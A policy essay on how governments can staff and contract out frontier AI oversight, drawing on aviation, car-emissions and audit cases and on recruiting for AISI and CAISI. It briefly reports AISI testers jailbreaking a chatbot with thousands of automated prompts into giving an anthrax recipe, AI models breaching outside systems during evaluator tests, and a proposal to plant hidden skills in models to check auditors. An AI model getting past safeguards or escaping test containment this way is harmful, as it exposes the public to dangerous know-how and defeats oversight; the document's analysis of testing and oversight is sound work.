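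The US has kept delegation but tightened its rules. Congress passed a reform law in 2020, and in October 2026 the 737 MAX 10 became the first airliner to be certified under all its requirements, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA made Boeing include an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor. Factory supervision has improved more slowly. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weak processes still limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, and made 16 recommendations.

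### When government staff fail

Government inspectors also miss faults. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. FAA staff were then signing the certificate for every new MAX, and they had not caught the fault. American Machinist reported that the FAA later fined Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations in the months around the accident. The agency had brought the final check in-house, but it still relied on Boeing's factory to do the work properly before that check.

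A government can also create the expert posts it needs but fail to recruit, keep and replace the staff to fill them. Behm (2026), then acting inspector general of the Department of Transportation, told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that a third of the inspector posts were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. He also said that the FAA sometimes carried out inspections by video when an inspector would usually need to be there in person. At the office overseeing another airline, SkyWest, turnover among managers led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of safety problems.

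A government salary doesn't guarantee honesty either. Behm described a Massachusetts police sergeant who gave false passing scores to at least three dozen applicants for commercial driving licences, some of whom had never taken the test. He accepted bribes that included a driveway worth over $10,000 and a snowblower. A state examiner normally doesn't start with the conflict of interest that a company's employee has when checking the company's product, but somebody still has to check the examiner.

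### Toyota and Volkswagen

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Complaints to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, blamed sudden acceleration for dozens of deaths, and some people suspected the electronic throttle and its software. Toyota and its suppliers had the expertise to examine this software, but the regulator had very few people who could, so in 2010 the government called in NASA.

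NASA's engineers studied the electronics and the code for about ten months. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous high-speed cases, but cautioned that this did not prove that none existed. The regulator therefore went without a proper answer for about a year after the question became urgent. It eventually got one from people who did not work for Toyota, because another part of the state had kept its own software engineers. A government may not need AI specialists in every regulator if it has a strong team that it can lend to them.

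Toyota agreed in 2014 to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the floor mats and pedals. A regulator can examine a floor mat without software engineers, so the lack of these specialists explains the delay over the electronics but not Toyota's concealment.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory tests and kept emissions low during them, but the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In Europe, a manufacturer could choose a testing company, pay it to test a new model, and take the results to the national authority of its choice for approval. Testing companies therefore competed for business from the manufacturers whose cars they tested. Deciding how to divide oversight work between governments and outside auditors includes deciding how to pay the auditors without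 creating this problem.

In the US, manufacturers also ran many of their own certification tests, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator had laboratories that could repeat them. The laboratories did not discover the fraud for several years, and the cars passed official tests as they did in Europe, because everyone used the kind of test that the software recognised. Researchers at West Virginia University, funded by a non-profit organisation, found the high emissions in 2014 by measuring cars on the road.

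After outsiders found the problem, California's engineers tested the cars in their own laboratory, established that Volkswagen's proposed repair had not solved it, and kept rejecting the company's explanations. An authority without a laboratory would have found this much harder. The regulators also had the power to withhold approval, and their refusal to approve the next year's diesel models, backed by their own tests, led Volkswagen to admit the deception in September 2015. It has cost the company more than €30 billion.

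Europe failed partly because national authorities did little with the available evidence. By 2011, scientists at the European Commission's own research centre had measured large differences between laboratory and road emissions. They had not identified Volkswagen's software, but their results were a good reason to look for it, and the national authorities had the power to investigate. Independent testers would have reduced the conflict of interest, but they could not have made those authorities act.

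### British government computing

The British cases involved losses of money and time rather than deaths. The NHS National Programme for IT began in 2002 to give every patient in England an electronic care record. The government signed very large regional contracts with a few suppliers, which had most of the technical expertise. Two of the main suppliers, Accenture and Fujitsu, had left by 2008. In 2011 ministers announced that they would dismantle the programme, at an estimated total cost of nearly £10 billion. Hospitals kept some useful parts, including systems for storing and sharing X-rays, so not all of that money was wasted.

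Officials could not easily see how far the software was from working in a real hospital, and found out when deadlines passed and hospitals complained. But ministers and officials, not the suppliers, had decided on a single national design and a hurried timetable, with too little involvement from the doctors and nurses who would use the records. In-house engineers might have warned them that the plan was unrealistic, but they might also have carried out the same bad plan themselves, as government teams sometimes do.

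The UK government's State of Digital Government Review, published in January 2025, found that contractors cost about three times as much as permanent staff on average. At that rate, a contractor costs more than a permanent employee once a department needs the person for over a third of the year, leaving aside the costs of recruiting and dismissing people. A department that needs a rare skill for four months may still save money by hiring a contractor, but it loses money if it keeps renewing the contract for ongoing work such as overseeing frontier AI.

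The review also described how heavily the public sector depended on suppliers for its digital work. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since no government needs to make its own laptops or run its own version of every commercial service. It becomes expensive when officials can no longer tell whether a supplier's proposal is good, a problem the Bell Report warned about in 1962.

### AI incidents in 2026

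The AI cases are too recent for a full account of the costs, and none involves a government that had formally delegated its oversight, but they do show who knew what when something went wrong. AI models entered the systems of outside companies during test runs by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates such models. The outside expertise was a source of risk in this case, because testing a dangerous ability can do harm if the tester doesn't contain the test. Government testers could make the same mistake. A government that hires such a contractor therefore needs someone who can judge how the contractor isolates its tests and whether its results are right.

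After the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, two private research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident and published their findings. Outside expertise helped here, because the public got an account from people other than the developer's own staff. But private researchers depend on access that a company can refuse. Governments can compel cooperation if their legislatures give them the power, and they would then need staff who could understand the records.

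Another of the year's incidents, a breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, happened in June but was not reported to the government until September. For up to three months, officials may have been unable to warn anyone or look for similar attacks elsewhere. A legal duty to report such breaches within days would probably have shortened that delay, but a testing laboratory in Canberra might not have. The laboratory would have been useful once the report arrived, when someone had to work out what the AI had done and whether it could happen again.

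## Dividing the work between government staff and contractors

Even a well-staffed testing body contracts out some of its technical work, so it needs a way to decide which work its own staff should do. Economists, American lawmakers and nuclear regulators have each answered part of this question.

### Six questions for each task

Transaction-cost economics began in 1937, when the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms employ people if they could buy everything they need from others. He answered that buying has its own costs, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms and check that the supplier keeps to them. Oliver Williamson later worked out that these costs are high when nobody can describe the result of the work in advance, or when the supplier learns so much from the work that the buyer can no longer replace that supplier. A contractor that has tested one company's models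 for three years knows things that no rival bidder does, so the agency will probably renew the contract even if the price rises or the work gets worse.

Williamson added in 1999 that some state work depends on loyalty and honesty towards the state, which contracts are bad at securing. His main example was foreign affairs, but AI tests that draw on secret intelligence have much in common with it.

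American federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" functions for government employees because these functions are considered too closely tied to the public interest for anyone else to perform. They include awarding contracts and setting policy. They usually don't include gathering information for officials or advising them, so a contractor could run every government test of a frontier model as long as an official made the final decision. That official might just sign what the contractor recommended, a risk the Bell Report warned of. Guidance from 2011 partly addresses this risk by telling agencies to keep enough of their own employees on work critical to their mission.

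Britain's nuclear regulator expects a company that runs a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for the safety work it buys, meaning the company must know what it needs and why, specify the work, supervise the contractor and review the result technically. International guidance similarly leaves nuclear regulators responsible for their decisions when they use outside experts. An AI agency could apply the intelligent customer test to its own contracts, signing each one only if it can name an official who meets it.

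These ideas can be combined into a procedure. The agency first sets aside decisions that bind other people or commit the state, such as ordering a model off the market, because officials have to make those. It then asks six questions about every other task:

1. Can the government specify the result before the work starts?
2. Can it check the result without taking the supplier's word for it?
3. Could it change supplier without losing the data, the software or the know-how?
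4. Can it find a supplier with no stake in the answer?
5. Can the supplier do the work without learning secrets it should not have?
6. Can the work wait for a contract?

If every answer is yes, a contractor can do the work. If the answer to any of the last four questions is no, good contract terms can often change it to yes. The government can insist on owning the software and data, choose and pay the supplier itself, obtain security clearances for the supplier's staff, or sign a standing contract before it needs one.

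Answering no to either of the first two questions is more serious. If officials can't specify the result, they should do the work themselves or alongside the contractor until they can. If they can't check the result, a contract won't help much, and the agency should first hire someone who can. The answers change over time, since a test that was a research problem last year may be routine this year.

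### Sorting eight oversight tasks

The table applies the procedure to eight tasks.

| Task | What decides it | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a dangerous test result | The decision binds others | Officials only |
| Tests using classified knowledge | Secrets | Government staff, with cleared researchers |
| Routine capability tests | Easy to specify and check | Staff while the volume is low, then contractors too |
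| Inventing new tests | Nobody can specify the result | Staff and grant-funded researchers |
| Writing test software | Easy to change supplier if the code is open | Either |
| Investigating incidents | Urgency | Staff in charge, contractors on call |
| Auditing company safety plans | Conflict of interest | Auditors whom the government chooses and pays |
| Drafting standards | Conflict of interest | Officials, with advice from companies and academics |

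The clearest case for government staff is testing with classified knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and a list of those steps would itself be dangerous. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American federal law by the AI developer OpenAI, acknowledges that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing, among other things.

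In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) argues that these advantages are a reason for the government to run the evaluations itself. However, she points out that other agencies hold most of the secrets. Staff at the US testing body, then called CAISI, would need clearances to receive them, and the agencies would need usable channels for sending them, which did not yet exist.

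Routine capability tests are easier to contract out. The agency can fix the questions, the model version and the number of attempts, then repeat some of the tests to check the scores. But Khan doubts that the agency needs contractors for this. Private assessors make sense when there is too much work for officials, as in FedRAMP, the federal programme that uses accredited firms to assess the security of cloud services. With roughly five frontier developers, the government might set up its own assessments faster and keep them more independent. This is a good argument for now, although Khan accepts that the volume could grow as companies produce more model versions and use more of them internally. Staff also need to run some routine tests to stay in practice.

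The choice of test software affects how easily an agency can replace a contractor. AISI's staff wrote the testing software Inspect and released it for free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If a contractor writes its tests in Inspect and has to hand over the files, AISI or a rival firm can rerun them, but if it uses private software, the agency may have to have the tests rebuilt when the contract ends.

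Governments can rarely wait for a tender before investigating an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government that wants reports this quickly needs people ready to read them. Outside specialists can help under a standing contract, but the agency should have more than one on call, because an evaluator's own test may have caused the incident.

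Excluding companies from writing standards would be a mistake, because they know a great deal that belongs in them. But Khan argues that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so she wants companies' contributions to go through published methods and independent validation, with the public body deciding the final text.

Auditing a company's safety plan suits outsiders in most respects, because comparing what the company promised with what it did is fairly easy to specify and takes a lot of time on site. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as European carmakers did with their testing firms. An experiment in India tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest.

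### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an independent environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these rules, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what the measurements usually cost.

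Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years and randomly put about half of them under a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
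- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back without warning to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

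Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. About 29 per cent of the audit readings at these factories falsely showed that a factory met the standard. For particulate pollution from boiler chimneys, auditors put 7 per cent of readings over the legal limit, while the colleges put 59 per cent over it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of factories as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

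Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cut their emissions.

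The experiment has two limits that matter for anyone copying it. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to nearly 10 per cent of them in the year before the study. Honest auditors would probably achieve less where the regulator has little power to act on their findings.

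AI audits are also harder to check than chimney readings. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company's managers took a safety warning seriously. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for model tests than for audits of safety plans. Assigning auditors at random also requires a reasonable number of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas Khan thinks no meaningful pool of qualified frontier AI auditors exists yet.

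Central payment is easier to transfer to AI auditing, where it may also matter more. An AI auditor who annoys one of five developers may lose a fifth of the market, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who lost one client could look for another among hundreds of factories.

### The arrangements on offer

Few of the arrangements that governments use or are considering for AI follow the Gujarat model. The table shows who controls each one.

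| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centre | Sponsoring agency | Sponsoring agency | Sponsoring agency |
| Specialist non-profit | Often the developer, by granting access | Donors or whoever commissions the work | The developer, and others if the non-profit publishes |
| EU AI Office tender | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
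| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | Whoever commissioned it; the state gets a yearly report on methods |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
| White House accord | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule |
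| Embedded evaluators | Developer, under a voluntary pledge | No binding rule | No binding rule |

A federally funded research and development centre is a privately run organisation, often managed by a university or a non-profit, that works for an agency under a long-term agreement. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory is one. These centres can see sensitive government data, and in exchange they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts. This makes them a good choice for tests that use classified knowledge. They are hard to replace, however, because after ten years a centre's staff may know more about the agency's work than the agency's own staff.

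Specialist non-profits such as METR can rely on donors instead of taking money from developers, but they still need the developers' permission to study unreleased models. A non-profit that expects to ask for access again next year has some reason to soften its criticism. An agency that hires a non-profit can reduce this problem by arranging the access itself and keeping the right to publish.

The European Commission chooses and pays its own contractors, so AI developers have no say in who is hired. In 2025 its AI Office put out a tender for technical help worth about €9 million, divided into lots by subject, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A tender takes months and has to describe the work in advance, so it suits building tests better than responding to an incident.

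California took a more permissive approach in a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. A verifier may charge the developer market rates if the fee does not depend on the result, and it must report its methods and funding changes to the state each year. A developer that commissions an assessment may also benefit in court, because an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

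Judging who is competent to verify AI takes technical staff, but the law itself appropriates no money for this work. An earlier version would have created a commission to write standards for the auditors, according to the California State Assembly. The final law instead directs the agency to draw on existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

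The draft Great American AI Act, which nobody had introduced as of July 2026, would make audits compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, CAISI would license the verifiers who do the audits and could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence or obsolete methods. Verifiers would send their audits to CAISI and would also judge whether a developer's plan was good enough, which is more demanding than checking whether the developer had followed it. Transformer noted, however, that developers would not have to follow the verifiers' recommendations. The draft would also protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

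Under the draft, developers would still choose their own verifiers from the licensed list. The draft lets CAISI charge fees to large developers, so Congress could have CAISI collect the audit money, assign the verifiers and pay them. This fairly small amendment would bring the system much closer to Gujarat's.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The company removes trade secrets and other sensitive material from the report before sending a copy to the state. It must keep the full version, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it. Officials will therefore have trouble telling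 whether the company removed sensitive material or findings that were merely embarrassing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A May 2026 version of the bill barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depend on the audit's result. Even under these sensible rules, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit on working for the same client did not prevent false reports either. Khan recommends both rotating auditors and selecting them independently, and the Gujarat evidence suggests that rotation alone would achieve little.

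The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is weaker than the Illinois law because it has no legal force. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but a company that disliked its auditor's findings could legally keep them from the government.

The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a model develops over months, which a short test before release can't show. Resident inspectors do a similar job at American nuclear power plants, but they work for the regulator, which limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. An evaluator working at a company's invitation is in a weaker position.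 A government could strengthen that position by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers, and legally requiring them to report serious dangers directly to its own testing body.

### The case for a mixed system

OpenAI proposes that the US divide the work among three groups. The government's testing body would evaluate the most capable models before release, assessors certified by that body would examine developers periodically, and independent auditors would check compliance every year. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and should not depend on one gatekeeper. The company has an obvious interest in this plan, since the testing body could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the testers missed their deadline.

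There is still a good case for using both government staff and contractors. Teams that use different methods are likely to miss different faults, and contractors can supply extra people when three developers release models in the same month. Each group can also check the other's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat and the FAA's inspectors did at Boeing.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British version in which AISI would help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories, would approve the firms that met them, giving government departments a list of suppliers to choose from. The plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

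That warning applies to any mixed system, because supervising auditors also takes experts. Khan notes that evaluating models, setting standards and certifying assessors all need the same few people, and that a new institution would have to learn all three jobs at once. A government that starts by licensing auditors may have nobody left to test models, and its licences will then rest on applicants' descriptions of their own skills. It is safer to build the in-house testing team first and license auditors once that team can tell good work from bad.

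A mixed system also needs a rule for how much of the supplier's work the staff repeat. Gujarat's 20 per cent is a reasonable starting point, but Duflo and her colleagues tried no other rate, so 10 per cent might have been enough. It matters more that the supplier can't predict which results the agency will check.

### Signs that an agency can no longer judge its suppliers

An agency can lose the ability to judge technical work while still meeting its deadlines and budget, so its managers have to look for other signs. One is that it never sends a report back. Another is that nobody on the staff has rerun a supplier's test in the past year. It is also a bad sign when a supplier helps write the specification for its own next contract, or when two suppliers disagree about a model and no official can explain why. If the agency keeps learning about faults from journalists or university researchers,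 its suppliers are either missing them or not reporting them.

Officials can look for signs of unreliable testing in the results alone. In Gujarat, far too many readings fell just below the legal limit, and anyone who plotted them could have seen this without visiting a factory. If law or company policy sets a threshold for dangerous capability and many models score just under it, officials should repeat some of the tests.

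An agency can also test its contractors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, government staff could train an open-weight model to have a hidden dangerous skill, mix it in with the ordinary models they send out for testing, and count how many contractors find the skill. They would need to use secure computers and a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill. If nobody at the agency knows how to build such a model, its managers should hire someone who does before they sign the next testing contract.

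## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

To rerun a contractor's test, an agency needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. Evaluation researchers design the tests and interpret the results, and engineers write the software that runs them. Biologists, chemists and other domain scientists can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Research managers decide which questions deserve months of work and which to drop.

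One test may need several of these people. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes how four AISI staff tried in spring 2026 to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. An engineer can write such an algorithm, but it takes a microbiologist, perhaps one with clearance to read secret material, to judge whether the recipe would work.

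### The pay gap

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) compares federal salaries with pay at AI companies. Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. The table shows these pay figures alongside AISI's.

| Employer | Annual pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £145,000 (about $195,000) | The most that staff below senior leaders can earn |
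| US government, non-executive | $195,200 | Cap in 2025 |
| US government, executive | $250,600 | Cap in 2025 |
| AI companies | Over $500,000 | Median for software engineers |

The American testing body is part of the federal government, so its technical staff normally come under the lower American pay cap, which is almost the same as AISI's. Higher pay therefore doesn't explain why AISI has more than three times as many staff.

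The EU AI Office uses the European Commission's general pay scales. In 2024 it advertised for technology specialists to work as contract agents. Pay for the top group of contract agents starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances. This starting rate isn't comparable with the ceilings in the table.

A researcher on AISI's maximum salary earns about $305,000 (£227,000) a year less than the median engineer at an AI company. For a team of fifty, the gap is about $15 million a year, as much as the American testing body's total funding for 2026.

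The gap is probably much larger for senior researchers. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The Indian Express. If a typical offer were $2 million, the gap for fifty people would be about $90 million, roughly AISI's annual budget. But company packages usually include shares that may lose value, and American pay is generally higher than British pay.

The American body could not afford many more specialists even if they were all willing to work for government pay. Fifty people at the federal salary cap would cost $9.8 million in salaries alone, nearly all of the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year.

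### Pay outside the normal scales

AISI pays its technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service salary. One job advert, AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, listed a base salary of £42,495 for a fairly junior level and an allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, which at least doubled the base salary. The institute also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, to a pension, according to AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. At this level the contribution is worth about £12,300, or 13 to 14 per cent of total pay.

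The allowance still leaves pay far below a company's offer. It probably helps by making the pay cut bearable for people who already want the job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, though nobody knows how many of them would have come without the allowance.

American agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the federal personnel office, but a non-executive's total pay cannot exceed $250,600. Paying that maximum would close less than a fifth of the pay gap with the median company engineer. Mahmood points to two ways around the limit. The personnel office could approve "critical position pay" for certain AI jobs, and Congress could let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on the flexible terms the Pentagon can offer some specialists.

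### Faster hiring

The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, showed in 2023 that a government could hire AI researchers quickly. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, its parent department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical staff. The Taskforce recruited from companies and universities and had the prime minister's personal support, which most government recruiters lack.

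Hogarth also reported that the research team's combined experience grew from 50 years in September 2023 to 150 years by the end of October. Headcount is a better measure because one veteran can add as many years of experience as several recent graduates who may know current models better.

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. This guards against ministers giving jobs to their friends, but it takes time. In the AI sector, hiring normally takes one week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, AISI asked the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help in competing for staff.

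They piloted "class approvals", under which AISI can make several appointments of a defined kind without asking permission for each person. The commission first allowed a small number, on condition that AISI put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly. It allowed more as it gained confidence in how AISI used them, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the names of the more senior recruits so that outsiders can check for favouritism. In its account, the commission presents this as a success but doesn't say how long AISI's hiring now takes.

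The published names show how much AISI relies on the arrangement. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people whom departments reported for April to September 2025. Fifteen worked at AISI, including heads of testing and alignment, engineers, researchers and a chief information security officer. The other 18 were on secondment from other employers.

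All 15 AISI appointments were for 24 months, and many will end between spring and autumn 2027. AISI can ask to extend a senior appointment, but the Civil Service Commission must approve the extension in advance, according to its *Exceptions*. A manager who waits until 2027 to ask may lose a large part of the testing team within a few months.

Until 2028, US agencies can use "direct-hire authority" to skip most of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI jobs. Mahmood thinks this makes it easier to choose a candidate, but that attracting suitable candidates is the harder problem.

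### Tours of duty, secondments and fellowships

People who would refuse a large pay cut for twenty years may accept one for two. Some AISI staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, used the same phrase in July 2026 when he told Congress how he hoped to staff CAISI, the American testing body. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he thought this would take more money.

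Short terms also bring in people who have recently worked on current models, which matters because knowledge in this field dates quickly. But newcomers need time to learn how government works, and they may leave soon after they become useful. An agency could lose less expertise by staggering the terms and keeping a permanent core of engineers and managers who maintain the tests and remember why their predecessors designed them as they did.

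A secondment avoids the pay problem if the original employer keeps paying the salary. In 2025 the British government's digital service took on a private-sector secondee for six months to lead work on its plans. The same arrangement would risk a conflict of interest at AISI if the secondee came from a company whose models it tests. American agencies can borrow staff from universities, research centres and non-profits and share the cost with them, which usually creates less of a conflict. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to exchange staff between their AI institutes, according to Entrepreneur UK's *UK–Australia Pact on Fast-Moving AI Security Risks*. Exchanges spread skills but don't increase the total number of specialists in government.

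Fellowships can be cheap for the taxpayer when someone else funds them. In January 2026 the British government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building open-source tools for public services, including transport and national security. Meta provided $1 million to fund them, according to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. This is fairly harmless when a fellow builds software to find potholes, but it would be a bad way to pay people who test AI models, since Meta makes such models itself.

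Mahmood suggests a part-time "reserve" whose members would work for the US government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. They could help an agency adopt AI tools or advise it during an emergency. But a reservist who spends the rest of the year at OpenAI shouldn't test OpenAI's models or its competitors'.

### Mission, early access and publishing

AISI offers recruits access to models before release, freedom from "product pressure" and opportunities to publish. Few employers outside the AI companies can offer early access, and a researcher at one of those companies usually sees only its own unreleased models. Xander Davies, a Harvard graduate who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a job in San Francisco.

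These attractions depend on decisions that recruiters don't control. AISI's early access relies on the companies' agreement, and losing it would make AISI a less interesting place to work and a less effective tester. AISI also keeps much of its research private, so some recruits will publish less than they hoped. In the US, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the testing body from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. Scientists build their reputations on published work, so this probably made recruitment harder.

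### The fate of government digital teams

Two earlier attempts to bring technologists into government, one British and one American, show what can happen after the first successful recruits arrive. The UK's Government Digital Service began in 2011 as a small team of designers and developers in the Cabinet Office. It launched GOV.UK in 2012, which replaced many separate government websites. It also gained the power to stop departments from spending on badly planned technology.

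Mike Bracken, who led the Government Digital Service, and several senior colleagues left in 2015. Two years later, the National Audit Office reported that the service had found it difficult to redefine its role as other departments built up their own digital teams. It survived, and in 2025 the government merged it with other central teams into a larger organisation. Its early influence came partly from a minister who wanted departments to obey it, and a testing body that relies on one minister's enthusiasm could likewise lose influence when that minister leaves.

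The American team, 18F, began in 2014. It hired technologists for fixed terms and charged other agencies for their work, but by mid-2016 it had lost more than $30 million. It helped to build Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many government services. On 1 March 2025 the Trump administration told the team's roughly 90 staff that it was eliminating 18F.

In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, a program to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. Mahmood reports that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Expressing interest takes less commitment than accepting an offer, and most of these people are unlikely to be frontier AI specialists. Still, the response suggests that many technologists will consider government work even after a well-known team lost its jobs.

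The agencies pay the fellows' salaries. Mahmood proposes that Congress contribute $50 million to cover a third of the cost, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The programme is centralised, so one campaign can recruit for dozens of agencies. But the Tech Force started only nine months after 18F closed, and the government had to recruit again without the experience of a team that had worked together for years.

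### Nationality and security clearance

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, which gives it a large pool of foreign engineers to recruit from. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. The main difficulty in hiring foreign engineers comes when the job involves secret information.

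The security clearance for regular access to secret material usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A researcher who arrives from California on a 24-month appointment will therefore qualify around when it ends. The highest clearance, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* reproduces an advert for an AISI post in chemistry and biology that required this clearance and was therefore largely restricted to UK nationals.

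Not every post needs vetting, so AISI can give unclassified work to foreign recruits. For secret work, it can borrow cleared scientists from defence laboratories and intelligence agencies. An agency that requires the highest vetting for every new post will exclude most of the world's AI researchers for little benefit. But if only two people can read the intelligence needed for a biological weapons test, the agency can't run that test properly when both are away.

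### Moving between companies and government

Testers who come from AI companies know where to look for problems, but they may also share the companies' assumptions, and those who hope to return have a reason not to annoy a future employer. Evidence from other regulators is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and coauthors found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued tougher cases than their colleagues. An official can impress a future employer by being lenient or by being good at the job, and which works better probably depends on how easily others can judge the work.

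Like testers, some politicians and advisers move to outside roles. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments agreed with the Cabinet Office that he had made numerous decisions in office affecting the technology and AI sectors (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). A UK parliamentary committee also told the government it was concerned about a global lobbying role for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Neither case is evidence that anyone softened a test, but such moves make it harder for the public to trust the people who oversee AI.

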